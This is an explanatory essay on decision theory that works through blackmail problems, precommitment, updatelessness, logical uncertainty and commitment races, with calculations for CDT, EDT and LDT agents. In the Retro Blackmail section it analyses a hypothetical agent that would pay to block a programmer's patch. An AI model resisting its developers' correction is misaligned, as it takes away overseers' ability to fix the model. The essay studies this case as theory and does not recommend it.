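Either cutoff can leave an agent open to extortion. The causal cutoff exposes a CDT agent to anyone who already has a copy of its code, and the informational cutoff can expose an agent that has just received a demand. Soares and Fallenstein describe three cases that distinguish the two cutoffs. In each, an AI researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains the source code of an artificial agent that has made a fortune on the stock market, and can predict from the code what the agent will do.

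### A demand that rests on a prediction

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while an agent that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher doesn't release the virus.

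Suppose the researcher steals the agent's code at 7, decides at 7:45 whether to release the virus, and sends any demand at 8. At 6:30, a CDT agent can install an instruction to refuse. The stolen code will then contain that instruction, so the rewrite causes the researcher not to release the virus. This makes the rewrite worth $100 million, and an EDT agent values it the same. At 8, with the virus already released, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so both agents pay if they haven't already committed to refusing.

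The early commitment can be worthwhile even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always targets agents that would pay, and targets refusers by mistake with probability ε. Refusing then costs an average of $150 million × ε, which is less than the $100 million demanded whenever ε is below two thirds. In general, the threshold is the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened, so commitment is hardest to justify when a small demand is backed by a large threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to publish something that would cost both sides $1,000,000. Refusing her is the better policy only if she targets refusers by mistake less than one time in a thousand.

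The commitment also has to last. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, points out that if an agent has merely adopted a policy of refusing, it could drop the policy when the demand arrives, and would gain by doing so. A blackmailer who foresees this will not be deterred. Pruss's remedy is to have an agent that can lower the value it places on an outcome but never raise it. Suppose such an agent attaches a penalty worth $60 million to giving in. Paying then counts as a loss of $160 million, so the agent prefers to refuse and lose $150 million. It could still make itself pay by penalising refusal until refusing seemed worse than paying, but it would then end up with an outcome it values at −$160 million when it could have had −$150 million.

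In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly suggests building a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, so that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. Neither proposal removes the causal cutoff, because a CDT agent will give itself a penalty or a vengeful streak only while the change can still affect the code that the researcher reads. If a designer built in the vengeful streak from the start, though, even the oldest copy of the code would show it.

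### An old copy of the code

In Retro Blackmail the virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher has the agent's *original* source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains this code and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to predict what the agent will do. If the agent is going to bind itself to refuse, the researcher can work this out from the original code and will not release the virus.

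A CDT agent will not bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein spell out its reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher will decide by working out what a copy of me, started from my original code, would do.
2. Whatever I do now has no influence on that copy.
3. If the copy would bind itself to refuse, the researcher will hold back, and I lose nothing whether or not I bind myself.
4. If the copy would not bind itself, the researcher will release the virus whatever I do. I then lose $150 million if I am bound to refuse and $100 million if I am free to pay.
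5. So binding myself never helps and may cost me $50 million.

If q is the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus, installing the refusal has an expected cost of $50 million × q. The agent can foresee that it will decline to install the refusal, and that the researcher will have foreseen this too, so q is close to 1. The agent therefore expects the demand and pays when it arrives.

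Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with an argument they would like a decision theory to capture. The copy is considering the same rewrite by the same procedure, so it will reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the agent installs the refusal, anyone who reads the original code will predict that and leave the agent alone. Step 2 is correct about causes, but steps 3 and 4 assume the copy could decide differently from the agent.

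The CDT agent would even pay to remain exposed. Suppose a programmer is about to patch it so that it refuses. If the agent is certain that the virus is coming, it expects the patch to cost it $50 million and would give up any smaller sum to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. The agent would then lose $149 million in all, which by its own reckoning is better than losing $150 million. If it thought the virus only 50% likely, it would pay up to $25 million. Had it been the kind of agent that accepts the patch, the researcher would have predicted this and it would have lost nothing. (If the researcher had no way of foreseeing the programmer's visit, the agent would be right to resist, since the virus would come anyway.)

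Having the agent follow whichever policy would have looked best at its first moment, before it had learned anything, works in Counterfactual Blackmail but not in Retro Blackmail. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the code that the researcher later steals would include any policy the agent adopted at its first moment. In Retro Blackmail, somebody wrote the original code before the agent first ran. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the copy is therefore causally disconnected from the agent in any comparison made "at or after the agent's inception". Even if the agent had put q at 1% at its first moment, refusing would still have meant an average loss of $500,000, rather than nearly $50 million.

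Self-modifying before the theft doesn't help either, since an archived copy will show the original code no matter when someone steals it. The programmer, however, can influence what every later reader of the code finds, so a programmer using CDT would write an agent that refuses.

An EDT agent does better in the interval between the theft and the demand. The researcher is trying to predict whether the agent will make this rewrite, so making it is strong evidence of what the researcher will conclude. If the researcher is a perfect predictor, the EDT agent expects to lose nothing if it binds itself and $100 million if it doesn't, so it binds itself however old the copy is.

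The agent loses this motive once the demand arrives. It then gives no weight to the possibility that the researcher held back, so it expects installing the refusal to lose it $50 million, and it pays. It would also spend up to $50 million to stop anyone from modifying it to refuse.

A CDT agent might still escape if it suspects that it is the copy, an idea that Cooper and colleagues examined for predictors in general. Suppose the researcher predicts by running the original code, and the real agent will pay if it has to. If the agent now deciding is the simulated one, installing the refusal saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real one, installing the refusal costs at most $50 million. The rewrite is worthwhile if the agent cares about the real agent's money and thinks it has more than one chance in three of being simulated. But a researcher who can deduce the answer by reading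 the code doesn't need to run it, and the agent then loses this reason to rewrite itself.

How much Retro Blackmail matters depends on the kind of agent. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, argues that humans hardly face the problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. This is plausible, but someone could archive a program's original code indefinitely and use it to predict the program's earlier self.

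### A message that carries only news

In Evidential Blackmail, the researcher asks for money without making a threat. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours, and it puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a message that explains the whole procedure and asks for the money. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

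| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $100 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing |

The expected losses are:

- paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The scandal itself costs $0.6 million on average under either policy. The remaining $99.6 million is what a paying agent expects to give the researcher.

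At any time before the message arrives, an EDT agent would commit to refusing, because its policy is evidence about which messages it will get but not about whether an executive has misbehaved. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would pay up to $99.6 million to have its mail destroyed unread.

The message rules out the two cells of the table in which the agent hears nothing. In the two that remain, an agent that pays has no scandal and loses $100 million, while an agent that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million, so an EDT agent pays. Refusing was attractive mainly because a refuser hears nothing and loses nothing in 99.6% of cases, and the message has ruled those cases out.

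A CDT agent has ruled out the same two cells, but it treats the scandal as something its choice can't influence. Whatever probability it gives to a scandal, paying adds $100 million to its losses, so it refuses both before and after the message and doesn't need to rewrite itself. Holding fixed whatever it doesn't cause made it lose badly in Retro Blackmail, but protects it here because the scandal doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of the agent. In this problem, only the informational cutoff does harm, and it harms only the EDT agent.

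An LDT agent also refuses, but it disagrees with a CDT agent about what would have happened if it had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares, who like Arbital use termites in place of a scandal, imagine asking this of agents that have refused. An LDT agent with termites would answer that the letter would never have come. A CDT agent would answer that it would have received the same letter, had the same termites and lost the money as well, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

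Yudkowsky and Soares find that self-knowledge doesn't protect an EDT agent from the termite letter, and that the agent pays even if it already knows that it will. Defenders of EDT often appeal to self-knowledge in cases like this. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent that knows its own inclinations well enough will usually stop treating its act as evidence about what caused them. But in the termite case, the connection between paying and good news comes from the rule for sending the letter, so nothing the agent learns about its inclinations can break it.

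A better defence is that the researcher has to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1% of the researcher's forecasts are wrong. Scandals are so rare that most of the messages reaching refusers would come from bad forecasts. An EDT agent that received the message would put the chance of a scandal, given that it refuses, at only about 28%. Refusing would cost it an average of $43 million, so it would keep its money. With scandals this rare, the agent pays only if the researcher errs less than about once in 500 forecasts. If a scandal were as likely as not, the agent would pay at any error rate below one in six.

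*Smoking Lesion Steelman* points out that an updateless version of EDT also refuses, and concludes that the problem gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT if agents should be updateless anyway. That seems right as a comparison between the theories, but it doesn't help an ordinary EDT agent that has already received the message, because that agent expects to lose $50 million if it becomes updateless.

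### A threatener who makes no prediction

The researcher's decision to release the virus depends on a scan of the agent, but a commitment can also be independent of the agent, like the price in a vending machine. Suppose the researcher has set the virus to spread at 8 regardless of the target, and only a payment of $100 million will stop it. An agent that refuses then loses $150 million, while one that pays loses $100 million. CDT, EDT and LDT agents all prefer to pay, and rewriting themselves at 6:30 wouldn't change that, because no policy they could adopt would prevent the threat or be evidence that it wasn't coming.

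A comment on *Blackmail, continued* suggests that an ordinary American prosecutor may threaten several charges, secure a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and otherwise ask for the harshest sentence available. A prosecutor who does this with everybody won't respond to signals that a particular defendant never gives in.

According to another comment there, whether refusers can make themselves known also depends on the blackmailer. Suppose the researcher is risk-neutral, can't tell targets apart, and knows only what fraction of them would pay. The researcher gains $100 million by releasing the virus if the target pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so releasing it is profitable on average when more than 60% would pay. A lone refuser among that many payers gets the demand anyway and loses $50 million more than they do. Its refusal could still be worthwhile if enough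 other targets reasoned the same way, because their choices would then change along with its own.

An agent may also be unable to tell the two sorts of threatener apart, and so have to choose one policy for both. If a share u of them are unconditional and the rest are perfect predictors, refusing costs an average of $150 million × u and paying costs $100 million, so refusing is better when u is below two thirds. If the agent could recognise the unconditional threateners, paying only them would be better still, but the others would then have a reason to look unconditional, or to become so before the agent commits.

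Arbital describes two ways LDT agents could settle such conflicts. In the first, everybody ignores blackmail, roughly defined as a threat to harm oneself in order to harm someone else. The definition would have to rule out threateners who change their own preferences and then announce that they simply enjoy releasing viruses. In the second, the target refuses just often enough to make extortion unprofitable. Using Soares and Fallenstein's figures, a target that refused slightly more than 40% of the time would deter a risk-neutral researcher. It would lose about $120 million on average when someone threatened it by mistake, compared with $150 million if it always refused. According to Arbital, such a weak deterrent may fail when easier victims are available, and nobody has yet derived either arrangement from first principles.

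### Refusing a threat that has already arrived

Schmied describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat is itself slightly bad for the predictor. Schmied says everyone agrees that a victim who can commit beforehand to refusing should do so. The disagreement is about victims who never committed and have now received the threat.

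Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues for paying. Someone can escape ruin by giving a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. To the suggestion that people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, he replies: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

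The small demand weakens the example as an objection to LDT. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the threshold above an LDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer targets refusers by mistake less than once in a million times. If the blackmailer makes that mistake once in ten thousand times, an LDT agent would pay, as Schwarz recommends. LDT and Schwarz disagree only when the blackmailer predicts accurately enough that a policy of refusing has the lower expected loss.

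Yudkowsky and Soares accept what follows in those cases. In their example, the blackmailer targets refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time, so a policy of refusing costs an average of $900, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An LDT agent therefore refuses even after it receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will lose it $1,000,000. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, apparently a slip for 0.11%. When the agent refuses, it also wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because a blackmailer could predict the switch, and an agent inclined to switch would receive more letters.

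The reply is that an agent's willingness to pay affects which threats people make. Schwarz grants this but says its importance depends on how one measures success. Agents that pay do far better than refusers when both face a demand, but refusers may do better over their whole lives because they face fewer demands. An engineer designing an agent would care about that lifetime result. But the best design depends on the environment, since someone might equally well set out to punish agents that use LDT.

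DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes two traits. The first is having commitments that other people observe and respond to, which is useful. The second is behaving as one would have wanted to commit to behaving, even though one never had the chance to influence anybody. DiGiovanni expects competition to favour the first trait and to work against the second where it harms the agent. On this view, an agent that missed its chance to bind itself gains nothing by refusing once the virus is out.

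The reply about which threats get made is still stronger here than the parallel argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. An agent that follows the recommended policy there loses money on half of all coin tosses, while a committed refuser suffers only when a blackmailer misjudges it or isn't predicting at all. If blackmailers predict well, it will seldom have to refuse. That is an excellent reason to become a refuser while the change can still affect who gets threatened. But for an agent that has already been threatened, the rarity of threats against refusers doesn't reduce the $150 million at stake.

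The table below shows how much better each agent thinks a policy of refusing is than one of paying. The predictors are perfect in every row except the last. As before, q is the CDT agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus.

| Case and moment | CDT | EDT | Cutoff that exposes the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail, before the theft | +$100 million | +$100 million | Neither |
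| Counterfactual Blackmail, between theft and demand | −$50 million × q | +$100 million | Causal, for CDT |
| Counterfactual Blackmail, after the demand | −$50 million | −$50 million | Either one for CDT, informational for EDT |
| Retro Blackmail, any time before the demand | −$50 million × q | +$100 million | Causal, for CDT |
| Retro Blackmail, after the demand | −$50 million | −$50 million | Either one for CDT, informational for EDT |
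| Evidential Blackmail, before the scan | +$99.6 million | +$99.6 million | Neither |
| Evidential Blackmail, after the message | +$100 million | −$50 million | Informational, for EDT |
| Unconditional threatener, at any time | −$50 million | −$50 million | Neither, since refusing prevents nothing |

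## Do the cutoffs apply to mathematical facts and to reasoning about other agents?

An agent can reach the informational cutoff just by finishing a calculation. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's follow-up to his original puzzle, replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the prize, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. This version is known as counterlogical mugging.

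Suppose the prize is again $1,000 and the agent hasn't worked out the digit. If it gives each parity a probability of one half, a policy of paying is worth $450 to it, as with the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent that will later have enough computing power to find the digit but has to choose its decision procedure now. It would probably want a procedure that still pays when faced with a proof that the digit is even. But once it has done the calculation, the request looks like a demand for $100 on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. CDT and EDT agents that haven't bound themselves by then will refuse.

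Nobody can know the result of a coin flip before a certain time, but no event ever settled the digit. An agent could in principle have known it all along, so the cutoff comes whenever the agent works it out. If two agents have seen the same things, the one with the faster processor may already have lost its reason to commit. If a rough calculation suggests that the digit is even, the motive weakens gradually, as it did with unclear evidence about the coin.

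The causal cutoff applies to the forecast but not to the digit itself, since a CDT agent never thinks that rewriting itself could change pi. After the scan, a CDT agent that hasn't worked out the digit expects to lose $50 by committing, just as it did with the coin.

### What would the agent have done if the digit were different?

After a coin lands tails, the predictor can find out how the agent would respond to heads by running the agent's program on the input "heads". It is much less clear how to run a program on a false statement of arithmetic.

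Nesov's example uses the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5. Suppose the agent's program computes this digit and pays only if it is odd. A predictor that runs the program will see it compute a 5 and pay. But the agent is asked for money only if the digit is even, and in that case it would refuse. To fix this, Nesov has the predictor find the test "is the digit odd?" in the code, replace its answer with "no", and run the rest. The altered program refuses, so the agent doesn't get the prize.

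This works well if the digit enters the program in one place. A commenter asks what the predictor should do if the fact is the parity of 0, and argues that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a mathematical fact were different. The result would depend on how the predictor's code handled the question, and an agent that knew that code would rewrite itself to get whichever answer benefited it. Nesov replies that the two cases differ in degree. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one identifiable calculation, while the parity of a small number affects so much of its thinking that changing it in the agent's program would be very hard.

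Even with a distant digit, the surgery can miss part of an agent's computation. Suppose two agents pay only if the digit is odd. One computes it openly, and the other also computes it by a disguised method that the predictor doesn't recognise. After surgery, the first agent refuses, but the second may still conclude that the digit is odd and pay. If it does, it collects $1,000 because part of its computation was disguised. Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption rules out problems like this, in which the reward depends on how an agent thinks.

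Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* consider two other methods. The predictor could tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does, but an agent able to check would discover the lie. Or the predictor could compare proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a falsehood. The predictor would use the statement with the shorter proof. If the program contains an explicit instruction to pay on an even digit, the proof that it pays is short, while the proof that it refuses has to include the computation of the digit.

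Perhaps a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This is a reply to the objection that some digits might have very short proofs of their parity, so that an agent could lose the prize through no fault of its own. If the fact were as obvious as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the answer before it could commit, and would never have had a motive to commit.

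The difficulty largely disappears if the predictor makes its forecast before anyone, including the predictor, can compute the digit. Nobody then has to imagine a different pi, because the predictor needs only its ordinary conditional probability that the agent will pay, given that the digit is even. Suppose it promises $1,000 times that probability if the digit is odd. An agent that commits to paying before the forecast still gains $450 on average.

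In the other versions, the agent also needs to know how far back the predictor's supposition goes. The agent could compute the digit before the scan and then decide whether to commit. If the digit is even, it declines. If the digit is odd, it installs "pay if even", which costs it nothing. A predictor that looks only at the installed instruction will pay the agent, so calculating first is worth an average of $500, or $50 more than committing without knowing the digit. But a predictor might instead suppose that the digit was already even when the agent computed it, and conclude that the agent would have declined. Calculating first is then worth nothing.

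### Choosing a program for a faster successor

To be updateless about the digit, an agent has to choose from a standpoint that doesn't include knowing it. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, by Scott Garrabrant, describes the tempting but mistaken idea of making the agent uncertain about which axioms of mathematics hold. A powerful enough sequence predictor will still continue the digits of pi correctly, because the program that generates them is shorter than one that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it. So the agent can be unsure of the axioms and still be nearly certain of the digit. Garrabrant concludes that the agent has to be updateless about the results of computations.

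Garrabrant's later account gives the updateless part of the agent a small, fixed computing budget. That part takes for granted whatever it can work out within the budget. For harder calculations, it chooses a policy that fixes an action for each possible result. The agent can write this policy as a program that does the calculations and acts on the results, instead of as a table, and any program it might write also amounts to such a policy. So choosing a policy for hard calculations means choosing which program to run once the agent has more computing power.

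An agent that can rewrite itself and expects a faster processor is already in this position. At 6:30 the slow agent writes the program that the fast agent will run at 9. The fast agent finds the digit but follows the slow agent's policy, so it is updateless about the digit. It is also the slow agent's successor, and Garrabrant claims that being updateless in this way and being a successor are the same thing.

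The account doesn't say which decision theory the slow agent should use. If it uses CDT, choosing before the calculation removes only the informational cutoff. Its successor is updateless about the digit but still takes as fixed any forecast based on a scan from before 6:30, so it won't pay the predictor who made it.

Garrabrant has some reservations about explaining agents through their successors, because predicting such an agent requires working out what it would turn itself into and then what that unfamiliar agent would do. A commenter replied that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision about what to become. That seems a fair point about whether to build the agent, but it doesn't make the successor any easier to understand.

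In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski develops a similar design using logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as a program runs. The agent has n steps of computing for a problem. After a much smaller number of steps, f(n), it uses its current beliefs to decide how it will use the beliefs it has after all n. In counterlogical mugging, it comes to pay whenever the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps.

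### How long should the first stage think?

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory and proposed something similar in 2011, objects that someone has to decide how much computing the first stage gets. If it gets too little, its probabilities may be so poor that it makes a terrible choice, but with too much it will work out facts it would have done better to be updateless about, and lose out in bargaining with others who reason about it from a distance. If several groups are building such agents, each has an incentive to give its own agent less time than would otherwise be best, so that it commits before working out what the others are committed to.

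Garrabrant left the amount of computing as an adjustable parameter and tried to prove that the agent does well when the parameter is high enough and the problems are hard enough. He conceded that this wouldn't solve the problem, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve. In Demski's version, a smaller f(n) lets the agent treat easier digits as open, but an agent that can't rule out easy falsehoods has to take some crazy possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it also gives no guidance on where to stop.

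Stopping early can do an agent serious harm. Demski and colleagues describe the starting beliefs of an agent with limited computing as "terrible", since a logical inductor can believe almost anything before it has had time to think. They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that is advantageous. In their mugging with test flips, this meant following the evidence exactly when the predictor's supposition left the evidence in place. To extend the idea to calculations, they need to say what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. One difficulty is that if the observation is the agent's entire list of beliefs, a statement describing that list is far longer than any statement to which the agent currently assigns a probability.

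### Working out what another agent will do

An agent can also learn what is in a box by thinking instead of looking. Suppose an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem has much more computing power than the predictor. The closed box is opaque, but by 8 a.m. the agent has simulated the predictor and knows whether the box is full. It then takes both boxes, as it would if they were transparent. Even a slow predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. Demski's two-stage agent avoids the problem by deciding to take one box before it runs the simulation. The predictor can follow that short early stage, so it fills the box.

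When two agents are each deciding what to commit to, both can lose by thinking. In the game of Chicken, Carol and Dan drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Carol's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dan swerves | Dan goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Carol swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Carol goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Dan scans Carol's program and predicts her perfectly. He commits to going straight if he expects her to give way to a committed driver, and otherwise he swerves. If Carol binds herself to go straight whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 1. If she leaves herself free, she will give way, so he commits and she gets −1. The table shows how much more Carol expects to get by binding herself than by staying free, where r is the probability she assigns, if she follows CDT, to Dan having already committed.

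| When Carol considers the rewrite | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Dan's scan | +2 | +2 |
| After the scan, before she works out what Dan did | −9 × r | +2 |
| After she works out that Dan has committed | −9 | −9 |

An EDT Carol still has a motive to bind herself after the scan, because doing so is evidence that Dan foresaw it and held back. She loses that motive once she deduces that he is committed, even if she has observed nothing about him. The deduction saves her from a crash if Dan would have gone straight whatever she was like. It hurts her only if he committed because he expected her to make the deduction and then give way.

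Dan may be in the same position as Carol, in which case each has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Suppose each gives a 5% chance to the other having already committed, and expects an uncommitted driver to notice a commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, while staying uncommitted is worth −0.05 even if two uncommitted drivers would both swerve. Both are therefore right to commit given their beliefs, and they crash because both do so.

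Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can commit too soon, with disastrous results. Which commitment comes "first" in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other, so the order in time can be misleading. Suppose Carol and Dan are going to play Chicken. On Monday, Carol simulates Dan and finds that on Friday he will bind himself to go straight without having considered her. She has to accommodate that commitment in her Monday decision, even though Dan hasn't made it yet. Going updateless is a particularly drastic move in this race because it is like making many commitments at once.

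Well-meant commitments can conflict too. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. They judge whether a demand is reasonable by different standard rules for dividing a gain, one using the Nash bargaining solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the first system can get any amount a and the second any amount b, so long as b is at most 100 and 2a + b is at most 200, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash rule picks the division with the largest product a × b, which gives the first system 50 and the second 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, which here is 66⅔ each. If the first system has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second to the Nash rule, each sees the other's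 demand as bullying, and by the time they meet it is too late for either to reconsider.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make this mistake, because they may have to act before they are wise enough to avoid it. They do better as a group if everyone learns more before committing, but each does better individually by committing earlier. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show how often the race would happen. In the calculation above, Carol and Dan each stay free if they think the other is more than 10% likely to have committed already. An agent that thinks for long enough to notice that others face the same temptation may well arrive at a probability above 10%. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He also recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

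### Does an updateless agent have any reason to avoid learning?

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless agents with limited computing power, thinks these races come from a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. If Carol's action depends on what Dan does, she can respond well to him, but he can exploit that dependence. Making her action independent of his prevents this, but then she will sometimes crash into him.

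Soto argues that if Carol learned everything and then decided which facts to use, she would face the same problem one level up. If her method of choosing facts depends on all the facts, Dan can exploit it. If it doesn't depend on them, she is being updateless about them.

Yudkowsky objected that this picture of agents afraid of information didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. In his view, an updateless agent learns freely and responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning therefore can't put it in conflict with its earlier or counterfactual selves, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent would specifically punish it for having learned something. Yudkowsky thinks the other agent would lose by punishing it.

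Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said that talk of being scared was a caricature for illustration. He meant that the agent has to use its early beliefs to choose whether its later actions will depend on a piece of information. No rule gives the right answer whatever those beliefs are. Two updateless agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

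In Chicken, both seem to be right about different things. Carol can safely find out what Dan has done if she has already settled how she will respond to each possibility. But she still has to choose those responses. Suppose a share u of committed drivers would have gone straight against anyone, so that she meets one of them with probability u, and everyone else predicts her perfectly. Never giving way is worth (1 − u) × 1 + u × (−10) = 1 − 11u, and giving way is worth −1, so never giving way is better if u is below 2/11, or about 18%. If Carol settles on never giving way because she puts u at 5%, and the true share is 50%, she will average −4.5 per game when she could have had −1. She could adopt a policy of estimating u first, but then other drivers would have a reason to influence the estimate.

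A participant in the discussion proposed a compromise in which Carol goes straight against a committed driver just often enough that the driver doesn't benefit from committing, which with these payoffs is slightly more than one time in eleven. Against a driver who would never have backed down, she loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if she always gives way. Soto worries that Dan might respond by committing to punish any notion of fairness too far from his own, and the two would then be competing again, this time over whose notion of fairness prevails.

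Soto also does not expect greater intelligence by itself to solve the problem of coordination. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will manage them. Coordinating with rivals may be more like playing Go against a copy of oneself, where the opponent gains every improvement too. More intelligent agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat, and Soto sees no general argument that the ways to cooperate will improve faster.

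### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One proposal would stop the race by keeping the agent updateless about what it observes but having it always act on the results of its own calculations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would still pay in counterfactual mugging with a real coin, but it would refuse to pay in counterlogical mugging once it knew the digit. The proposal's defender thinks such cases are rare, and that the agent could often make a separate commitment when it saw one coming.

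Refusing to pay may not seem like much of a loss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines a predictor that comes back every week with a demand for money based on the same digit of pi. It suggests that even people who would keep paying if the demand were based on a coin flip might come to feel that they were wasting money on a world that isn't real.

Soto first objects, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no sharp boundary between calculation and observation. An agent might find the digit by computing it, reading it off a calculator or looking it up in a book. If only the first counts as calculation, the agent refuses to pay when it has computed the digit itself but pays when it has read it in the book, although it knows the same thing in both cases. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the reverse case, in which a safe opens once someone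 solves a mathematical problem, so not knowing an ordinary fact about its contents feels just like not knowing the solution. One reply to Soto is that an agent with unlimited computing power could settle every mathematical question but would still be uncertain about what it hadn't observed. This distinguishes mathematical facts from facts that require observation, but leaves open how an agent should treat a mathematical fact it learned from a book.

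His second objection is that if all the other agents updated on calculations, a single agent that didn't could gain by committing before thinking. Nobody could gain this way if everyone updated, since each would work out what the others would do and respond sensibly. But once Carol deduces that Dan will go straight, she gives way, so if Dan knows this about her, he has every reason to commit. She could protect herself by committing earlier, but she would have to do so before thinking much about him, which the proposal was meant to avoid. The proposal's defender accepts that the agent will lose some value this way. In Chicken, Carol loses 1 each time she meets a committed driver, but in return she never crashes into a driver whose commitment she has worked out.

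## Can an agent honour a commitment it would have made but never did?

An agent can always act as though it had made the commitment. A hitchhiker that reaches town without having committed to pay can still hand over the $1,000. The dispute is over whether it has a reason to. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay, and no reason to switch to a theory on which they should. So any argument for escaping the cutoffs has to start with a claim about which theory the agent should have been using all along.

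### The plan that looked best at the beginning

Meacham proposed such a theory, which he called committal decision theory in a 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory when he published it in 2010. It ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem here consists of the agent's beliefs, its values and the acts available to it at that moment. The score of a strategy CS is

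CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic gives the agent's initial credences (the probabilities it started with) and iu gives its initial values. The agent performs whatever act the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its present problem. It doesn't need willpower, and it doesn't need to have made a plan.

When the colon is read evidentially, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w given that the agent follows CS. When it is read causally, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability that w would come about if the agent followed CS.

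Both versions remove the informational cutoff. An agent can still act differently after seeing heads than after seeing tails, because a strategy takes present beliefs as an input. But what the agent saw doesn't affect how strategies are scored, so the outcome that didn't happen keeps its initial weight.

The causal version only moves the causal cutoff back to the agent's beginning. Suppose a program first runs on 1 January and a predictor scans it in June. The strategy it has followed since January influences that scan, so a cohesive CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem even though it never rewrote itself. If the predictor instead worked from the source code in December, before the program ran, no strategy could have influenced the forecast, and the agent takes both boxes. (For the same reason, it still gives in to Retro Blackmail.)

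The table applies this to counterfactual mugging with a $1,000 prize. Each entry is the value of paying minus the value of refusing, as judged by an agent that has already seen heads.

| Theory | Scan after the agent began | Scan before the agent began |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT or EDT | −$100 | −$100 |
| LDT, after conditioning on heads | −$100 | −$100 |
| Cohesive CDT | +$450 | −$50 |
| Cohesive EDT | +$450 | +$450 |
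| LDT with initial credences | +$450 | +$450 |

The rule also helps in cases without a predictor. Meacham takes one from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes, each half the size of the one before. A piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece leaves her better off, so if she follows CDT or EDT, she takes them all and ends up with −9. Under the cohesive rule, she can stop after some finite number, as she would have bound herself to do. Meacham concludes that Eve's inability to bind herself doesn't excuse the standard theories, since another theory avoids the loss without binding.

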